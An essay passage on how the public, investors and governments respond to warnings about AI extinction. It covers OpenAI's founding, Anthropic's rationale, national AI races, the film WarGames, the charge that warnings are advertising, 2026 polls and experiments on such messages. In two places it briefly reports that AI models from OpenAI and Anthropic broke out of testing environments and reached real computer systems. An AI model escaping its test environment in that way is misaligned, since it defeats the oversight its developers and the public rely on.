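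On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation. In June, Altman proposed a laboratory aimed at creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". They and several others announced OpenAI that December. The emails became public through a lawsuit Musk later brought against OpenAI.

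In his email, Altman accepts that AI is dangerous but denies that anyone can prevent its development. In Stuart Hall's terms, this is a negotiated reading, like that of a worker who accepts the argument for wage restraint but still strikes. The founders also worried about who would control AI. During a September 2017 argument over how to run OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and objected that Musk's own plan would let him become the dictator.

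Bostrom warned that developers in a race would be tempted to neglect safety, and he had not advised anyone to start a rival laboratory. He did not ask people to give up on superintelligence, but he wanted work on safety to get ahead of work on making AI more capable, and he wanted the benefits to go to everyone. OpenAI's founders publicly adopted the aim of sharing the benefits, but by adding a competitor they made it harder to keep safety work ahead.

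In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman helped found OpenAI, so he is a good witness on the last point. The larger claim can't be measured, and he may have been teasing, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel peace prize for it. By then Yudkowsky was one of OpenAI's harshest critics. In 2021 he had written that nothing else Musk did could make up for the damage done by OpenAI's launch. He thought it had destroyed the cooperation emerging between researchers and turned AI into a contest over who would own it.

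### Building AI to make it safer

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues later made a similar decision when they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had already helped write one of the warnings, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential paper on how AI systems could go wrong. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, led Anthropic's first round of investment, also in 2021.

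Anthropic set out its reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It expects very powerful AI to arrive soon and believes nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study those dangers. A leading company can also influence what its rivals do and what governments require. Anthropic acknowledged that this approach could speed up AI development. It said it had kept the first version of its model, Claude, from the public in 2022 and released it only when the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

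Critics reply that every new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and that a company that depends on investors and customers will find its promises harder to keep each year. They also point out that anyone can argue that a careful developer is better than a careless one. Altman used this argument against Google, and Anthropic's founders could use it against OpenAI. If each group believes it is the careful one, each has a reason to start another laboratory, whether or not any of them is right.

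On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main complaint, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. According to the Center's newsletter, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have had the same objection.

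The statement accuses Anthropic of acting against its own warnings, not of misunderstanding anyone else's. In 2023, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the Center's earlier statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They and the Center's organisers agree that AI could be catastrophic, but disagree about whether building it makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

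A calculation with invented numbers shows how a small difference in risk can change the answer to that question. Suppose a careless company will build powerful AI first, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A careful company then enters the race, with a 30 per cent chance of winning and only a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. But the competition makes the careless company hurry, so its chance of disaster if it wins rises to 25 per cent. The overall risk is now 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 25, or 20.5 per cent, slightly worse than before. If the competition had raised the careless company's risk only to 22 per cent, the overall risk would have fallen to 18.4 per cent. The careful company lowers the overall risk only if its rival's risk stays below about 24 per cent, and nobody can measure such risks that precisely.

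We can't know how AI would have developed without the warnings. Much of the progress came from people the warnings did not inspire. Academics in Toronto built the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in the field, and researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017 while trying to improve translation. Google and others would probably have built powerful AI eventually. But OpenAI built much larger transformers sooner than most rivals did, and the success of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google to release its own chatbot. The warnings also created much of the field of AI safety, including the research that Musk funded before he helped found OpenAI. They probably sped up both the technology and the attempts to control it, and we can't tell from the available evidence which they sped up more.

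### Governments and the race

A government may reason about a rival country as Altman did about Google. Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that AI brought "threats that are difficult to predict", and in the next sentence said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. JD Vance also linked danger to rivalry when he said, in a reply about *AI 2027*, that China would carry on if America paused.

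Trying to get ahead of other countries in AI reverses the meaning of some warnings but not others, depending on the danger they describe. If the warning is that a hostile state could use AI to break into computers or design weapons, getting ahead of that state is a sensible response, though it may alarm the other side into speeding up too. If the warning is that nobody will be able to control the AI, a national lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down. Many warnings describe both dangers, and national security officials will naturally notice the foreign threat.

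Some authors also want governments to race to build AI. *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that the United States and its allies must build it before China does. An official who takes the essays as a reason to hurry has read them correctly. Five months after they appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The timing suggests that the essays influenced the commission, but Congress created it in 2000 to watch for threats from China, so it might have reached the same conclusion without them.

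In February 2025, Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That July, the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Critics may think Vance's position reckless, but he had plainly heard the warnings about safety and disagreed with them rather than misreading them.

Other governments have responded to warnings with safeguards, and so has the same government under another president. In November 2023, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an order requiring companies to share the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible*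 film about a rogue AI, and that if he had not been worried before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden had been meeting scientists about AI for months, so the film can only have played a small part. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### *WarGames*

The best-known case of a film leading to a government policy is *WarGames* (1983). In the film, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games accidentally dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016). President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the weekend after it opened. A few days later, he interrupted a meeting about nuclear missiles to describe the plot, then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later,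 Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought.

In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that put the National Security Agency in charge of setting security standards for government computers. Members of Congress feared that this would give a spy agency power over civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that gave much of the job to a civilian agency.

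Reagan asked about the break-in rather than the film's main message, which comes when the computer plays through every possible nuclear war, finds that nobody wins and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". The break-in is mostly there to start the plot, but the writers had taken care over it. They had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been warning officials about this kind of weakness since 1967, and he told them that a determined outsider really could get in. Through the film, Reagan noticed a warning that experts had struggled to bring to a president's attention.

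The directive had other causes too. The Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981 and was about to publish its first standards when Reagan saw the film. His question gave officials who already wanted a stronger policy a reason to ask for one. Some young viewers found the hacking more appealing than alarming. Hackers used computers to call one number after another until a machine answered, and named the technique "war dialling" after the film. The founder of DEF CON, the largest hackers' convention, chose its name partly as a tribute to the film.

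## Are experts' warnings about AI taken for advertising?

An expert who warns that AI could kill everyone also implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful. Many critics therefore treat such warnings as advertising, especially when they come from AI companies or their staff. These critics usually understand the warning but doubt that it is true or suspect the speaker's motives. The people who reverse the message, if there are any, are investors and customers who want the product more after hearing about the danger.

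### From GPT-2 to Jacob Coxon

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text, but published only a much smaller version. It said it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation, and newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping its work, spreading fear and making its results hard to check. Others thought it sensible to practise caution before more capable models arrived.

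OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already published their own copy. In July, between releases, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The publicity may have helped, or Microsoft may simply have been impressed by the research.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to mean "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Richard Seymour, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, Jacobin, 2026). Vinsel was mainly complaining about academics and journalists. A critic who says Facebook can control its users' minds, for example, has accepted what Facebook would like advertisers to believe. Later writers applied the word to companies that warn about their own products. That charge is more serious,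 because a company earns money if people believe its product is powerful, whereas Vinsel's critics mostly gained attention.

Critics made the same complaint about an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, published in March 2023. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the harms of language models, replied that the letter was itself hype. They said it focused on imaginary digital minds and ignored the workers and artists whom companies were already exploiting. No company paused, and Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

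On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," evidently expecting the usual objection. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), put the audience at more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reported 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI received.

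Coxon's argument was narrower than many summaries of it. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He wrote that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the aims people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on 12 September published an essay calling for slower development. Altman and Musk supported it.

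Brian Merchant, a journalist who has often accused the industry of "doom marketing", tries to explain in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) why this warning spread when earlier ones had not. He suggests that in 2023 the public could still dismiss the heads of AI companies as eccentrics. By 2026 their companies were far richer, many more people used their products, and many resented their conduct and data centres. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems.

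### Advertisement, side effect or distraction

Critics who compare warnings with advertising make at least three different claims, and each needs different evidence.

Some critics think AI companies deliberately use warnings as advertising. Merchant defines doom marketing as using talk of catastrophe to impress the technology's power on "investors, partners, consumers, and the state". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress potential investors, and the article's full title says the industry wants to "fill its pockets". The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Showing that a company benefits from a warning doesn't prove intent. To prove it, a critic would need something like a memo in which executives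 plan to frighten people for money.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He jokes that if AI can destroy civilisation, it can surely answer your emails. AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, so they need people to believe that the technology is powerful enough to justify the investment.

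Coxon's sincerity does not answer this, because Serazio does not question it. Serazio's claim is about how audiences respond, and supporting it would require a reception study. He examined more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, but those findings describe the advertisements' content rather than viewers' responses. The advertisements he describes also promise help with book clubs and children's fan letters. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, one might expect companies to use it in their television advertisements.

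A third group of critics objects that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but thinks they are wrong. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He argues that researchers describe it as having goals because this helps them predict its behaviour, but then mistakenly treat those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This disagreement is about AI itself and doesn't depend on whether anyone makes money from it.

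These critics emphasize different harms. Marx thinks the greater threat is environmental. Merchant lists mass surveillance, military targeting and software sold to replace workers. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), argues that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and that people who do not know the technology well are more likely to accept its mistakes. If so, a warning that overstates AI's abilities could do harm even if it did not help sell AI. A large experiment found no sign that such warnings draw attention away from present harms.

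### Sincere and profitable

A locksmith who warns a customer about burglars may profit from the warning and still be right. The same is true of an AI company, so a profitable warning is not necessarily false or insincere.

The industry's private statements are better evidence of what its people believe than its public ones, because they were not meant for customers. Emails made public by Musk's lawsuit show that OpenAI's founders were discussing the dangers of AI before they had a chatbot, so it is hard to believe that they invented their fears to sell one. But Altman was also trying to interest Musk in a new laboratory, so his emails were partly a pitch.

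The emails also come from founders, and ordinary employees may think differently. Coxon's posts are an insider's account of what his colleagues believed, and Merchant reports that several researchers still at Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed it. Because they did so publicly, a determined sceptic could discount them too. Seymour describes Hubinger's reply as officially sanctioned, while Stanciuc calls it unprompted. Either way, it was an odd advertisement, because Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to have one. A company might like customers to think its product is powerful, but it has less reason to tell them that it may not be able to control the product.

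Coxon also left the industry, which makes a commercial motive unlikely in his case. Many researchers with no product to promote share the fear. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some of them worked for AI companies, but many were academics.

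This evidence counts against the idea that the warnings are a deliberate stunt, but it does little to rebut Serazio. It also leaves room for a less obvious connection between belief and money. Investors may have preferred founders who sincerely thought AI would transform or end the world, because such people are ambitious. The industry's leaders would then tend to hold alarming beliefs, even if none of them had adopted those beliefs for profit.

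Some writers take the warnings seriously because they distrust the companies. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, urges readers to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in *Current Affairs*, uses the companies' own statements to argue for taking the technology away from them. Neither argument depends on believing that the companies are honest or well run.

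### Investors, customers and regulators

If warnings of extinction work as advertising, they should make investors and customers more eager to buy, or governments more generous. Some evidence about each group emerged in autumn 2026, though none came from a controlled test.

Anthropic published its share prospectus in October. If the company were using danger to impress investors, we would expect the prospectus to emphasize it, and at first sight it does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, and calls the risk factors the wildest in IPO history.

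American law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, and a long list of risks also protects a company from being sued. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the danger of extinction seriously, read Anthropic's prospectus closely and thought it played the danger down "quite a lot". He said it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the difficulty of controlling AI mostly as a routine engineering problem. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as it could. The theory that companies warn about AI as deliberate marketing predicts the opposite, at least when the audience is investors.

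The warnings did not frighten investors away. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November by selling shares at $83, and that the shares closed 17 per cent higher on their first day, at $97.17. Investors may have found the talk of danger exciting, ignored it as legal boilerplate, or believed it and bought anyway. They also had more ordinary reasons to buy. Mowshowitz notes that the company had generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year.

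Share prices had also moved on 14 September, the first day of trading after Amodei's essay. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Nvidia fell more than 3 per cent that morning and an index of chipmakers almost 6 per cent, while Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each rose between 1 and 2 per cent. 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) adds that SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10 per cent in Tokyo. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 index of large American companies closed down only 0.48 per cent.

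The pattern suggests that investors were thinking about spending, not extinction. Gil Luria, an analyst, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, Microsoft and Google could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they had, while the companies that sell them chips would lose business. An investor who expected extinction would have had no reason to buy Microsoft shares. Luria doubted that progress would slow, since no company had announced that it would stop training models.

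Even this reading is uncertain, because oil was above $105 a barrel, bond yields were climbing and traders expected interest rates to rise that week. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed yet, so nobody could see how investors revalued the companies that had given the warning. SoftBank's shares, the nearest available guide to how investors saw OpenAI, fell. Altman confirmed that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. A company trying to profit from the publicity would more likely have hurried to list, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

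The evidence about customers is thinner. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, but only the last three weeks of that quarter came after Coxon's posts. To find out whether warnings help sell AI, a researcher would need to compare sales among similar customers who had and hadn't heard one. The effect may also depend on the customer, since an army or a bank's security department might want the most formidable system available, while a parent choosing a homework tool probably would not.

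A company might hope that warnings would bring it government contracts, or strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. But in the quickest political response to Coxon, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, noting that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. Merchant does not believe that AI will exterminate anyone, but he thought the idea might still strengthen public opposition to the companies. If he is right, doom marketing is risky for them.

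### What the public thinks

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fifty-nine per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Asked to explain why in their own words, about 36 per cent of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, often climate change, and about 23 per cent did not believe that AI would cause extinction. Some thought AI was not dangerous yet, or that people would keep it under control. The main objections were about the danger itself and its importance relative to other problems, not the signatories' motives.

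Politico asked about motives in an online poll of 2,064 American adults, which Public First conducted on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it. Another 26 per cent thought the leaders were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful or important. The critics' view is common but far from dominant. These answers make it hard to express Serazio's opinion that a warning can be both sincere and an advertisement.

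The same poll asked how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity:

| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 17% |
| "Significant" | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Very small or none | 22% |

The first three rows add up to 63 per cent, which news reports rounded up to two thirds. The bottom figure comes from Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. More people called the warnings marketing than thought the risk very small or absent, so at least 4 per cent of the sample, and possibly many more, called them marketing without dismissing the risk.

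"Terrified" may be too strong a word for what the poll found, since calling the risk moderate doesn't show how much a person worries about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June. In it, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most of those who expected extinction therefore considered other political issues more important.

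Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47 per cent of those polled must have held both opinions. Distrust of a speaker makes a warning reassuring only if the listener thinks such speakers warn more often when there is no danger, and most of the public does not seem to reason that way. People may also distrust the companies because they believe the warnings, since someone who thinks a company is knowingly risking everyone's life has good reason not to trust it.

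When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI doing harm by itself. The majority is therefore closer to Merchant than to Coxon on the main source of danger, although most of the public worries about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, likewise found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

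Polls on what people want done have produced different results, largely because they offered different choices. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent said AI was good enough already and that developers should pause, while 31 per cent wanted them to continue. That poll had no middle option, so some people who wanted a slowdown presumably chose a pause. CBS found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 per cent chose slowing down, while 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

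### Did the warnings cause the worry?

Politico's interviews began five days after Coxon's posts and one day after Amodei's essay. We can't tell from a single poll whether either man influenced the results, because we don't know what the same people would have said a month earlier.

Comparing it with an older poll is risky too, because the two polls sampled different groups and used different words. In June, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, and in September, 37 per cent of adults called it almost certain or a significant risk. The ten-point difference may not mean that anyone changed their mind, since a person who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of extinction might reasonably call it "significant" but not "likely".

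Where pollsters repeated a question, the changes in answers do not clearly match the warnings. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53 per cent said more harm, little changed from March, but a warning about extinction might not affect what people expect from day to day. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives in the latest survey. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings, so the warnings alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals may have heard more of them, trusted them more, or come to dislike the companies for other reasons.

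News from the same time that AI models had broken out of their testing environments could have alarmed people even if Coxon had stayed in his job. His warning may also have spread because people were already worried, since people share posts that express what they already fear. Merchant attributes Coxon's huge audience to the public having already turned against the companies.

Asking people whether they had heard of Coxon would not solve the problem, because those who had would probably follow the news more closely and might have been more worried to begin with. The surveys of anti-drug advertising had the same difficulty. Only a randomised experiment could show what effect the warning had.

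## What do experiments show about AI stories and AI warnings?

Since 2023, several teams have tested AI warnings by questioning people who had just read or heard one. Far fewer studies have tested AI stories, so the best evidence about frightening fiction comes from studies of two films about other disasters.

### Two disaster films

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Many commentators expected it to turn the public against the arms race.

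*Before and after the day after* describes telephone surveys of random samples of Americans, conducted that same evening before and after the film. The film did not transform people's views of weapons or nuclear war. The researchers also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was that the public rallied behind President Reagan. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, later said he had hoped it would prevent Reagan's re-election, so by that standard it backfired. But ABC followed the film with a live discussion that began with Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, and viewers may have been responding to him.

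Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought that reports of the opinion polls gave the wrong impression. They surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. Their questions included how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite this survey as evidence that the film mobilised the public. Both accounts could be right, because a film can make people think about nuclear war more often without changing their opinion of missiles.

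Researchers studying a film's effects should also question people who did not watch it. In one survey, students who saw a film about nuclear war became more negative about nuclear weapons, while 316 who had not seen it became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The publicity may have made those who had not seen the film think about nuclear war too, but in less gloomy terms than the film did. Most other studies did not find this pattern.

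*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a better test of misreading because its makers stated their aims before its release. In the film, global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a sudden ice age. According to *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), the director, Roland Emmerich, presented himself in interviews as trying to alert the public to climate change. The marketing executives, however, sold the film as an action-adventure.

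Reusswig and colleagues questioned 1,118 cinemagoers in six German cities before and after the film, and telephoned 149 of them about four weeks later. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, gave 300 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, a two-part questionnaire to fill in before and after the film. Afterward, the Norwich viewers were more worried about climate change but less likely to believe it would cause extreme events. The German viewers were more willing to act but thought climate change less probable.

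The film therefore backfired on one measure and succeeded on another. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that its depiction of climate change surprised people used to hearing about slow warming and distant dangers. Lowe and colleagues found that viewers had trouble telling the science from the drama. A viewer might rightly doubt that an ice age could arrive so suddenly, and have the film's version in mind when answering a question about "climate change". That viewer would give a lower probability without having become more sceptical about warming.

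Films about AI might have a similar effect. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that *The Matrix* and the *Terminator* films make an AI takeover seem like a supervillain story, but they did not test this. If they are right, such films could make people more uneasy about AI but less likely to take the danger seriously.

Because the German and Norwich researchers questioned the same people a few hours apart, outside events are unlikely to explain the changes. Some viewers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, although the Norwich interviewers tried to prevent this by saying they came from the university and not mentioning its climate research centre. The State of SIE, a guide to entertainment with a social purpose, features a US study in which Anthony Leiserowitz compared people who had seen the film with people who had not. The filmgoers were more worried, but people already worried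 about the climate may have been more likely to see it.

### Killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents of the ban accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in a 2018 study, which they describe on the political-science website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have the films in mind. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

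Neither the reminder nor the label changed opinion overall. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that people supported a campaign for a ban just as much when she used its real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as when she described it neutrally. She concluded that people are frightened by the robots themselves, not by what campaigners call them.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. The first result may only reflect the kind of person who enjoys science fiction, since nobody was assigned to watch the films. The evidence for the reminder's effect is stronger because the researchers deliberately varied the order of the questions, but the effect appeared only among the keenest fans. When asked to explain their views, most people gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons and few mentioned science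 fiction, although people don't always know where their fears come from.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, combined short texts with pictures, some showing frightening AIs from films. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent among people who read no argument about it, 59 per cent among those who read a hopeful sentence, and 55 per cent among those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

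One experiment did use a whole film. Some participants watched a film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others watched a different film. The first group had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward. People with a clearer understanding tended to see more connection between the robots and themselves, and those who saw a connection were more willing to buy or use a robot. The results held two weeks later. Some of these relationships are only correlations, but the experiment suggests that a story can make a machine more attractive by making it familiar.

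These studies provide very little evidence about AI fiction. Reminding people of films they chose to see is different from showing them one, and a picture of a film's robot leaves out the plot, which usually contains the warning. None of the researchers randomly assigned people to a cautionary story about AI and then asked what they thought it was warning about. The effect of *WarGames* or *AI 2027* on an ordinary audience is therefore unknown.

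### Extinction headlines and present harms

The evidence about factual warnings is better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

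Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with a short introduction. The second read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style.

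In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up different judgements, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they used all three questions.

The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

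| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same (1–10) | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
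| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as it would if about one reader in four had moved up one point and the rest had not changed. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only rating that fell was for the impact of present harms in the second experiment, and that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe became more convinced that AI could cause present harms as well.

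People thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they read. But they rated the impact of the existential outcomes, if they happened, about the same as that of the present harms and even the benefits. This is strange if they were imagining human extinction. They may have pictured something much milder, or given high scores to everything that sounded important. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask people what they thought the headlines meant, so we can't tell.

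The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people dismiss present harms, at least immediately. They do not settle whether it distracts institutions, because a survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, while a parliamentary committee has to divide its time between extinction and problems such as biased hiring software. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems, which leaves open the possibility that it distracts institutions.

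### Which message makes people want to act?

Campaigners usually want to know what will make people act, which ratings of concern don't measure. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The researchers wrote eighteen messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They each did this fifteen times, producing almost 16,000 sets of choices.

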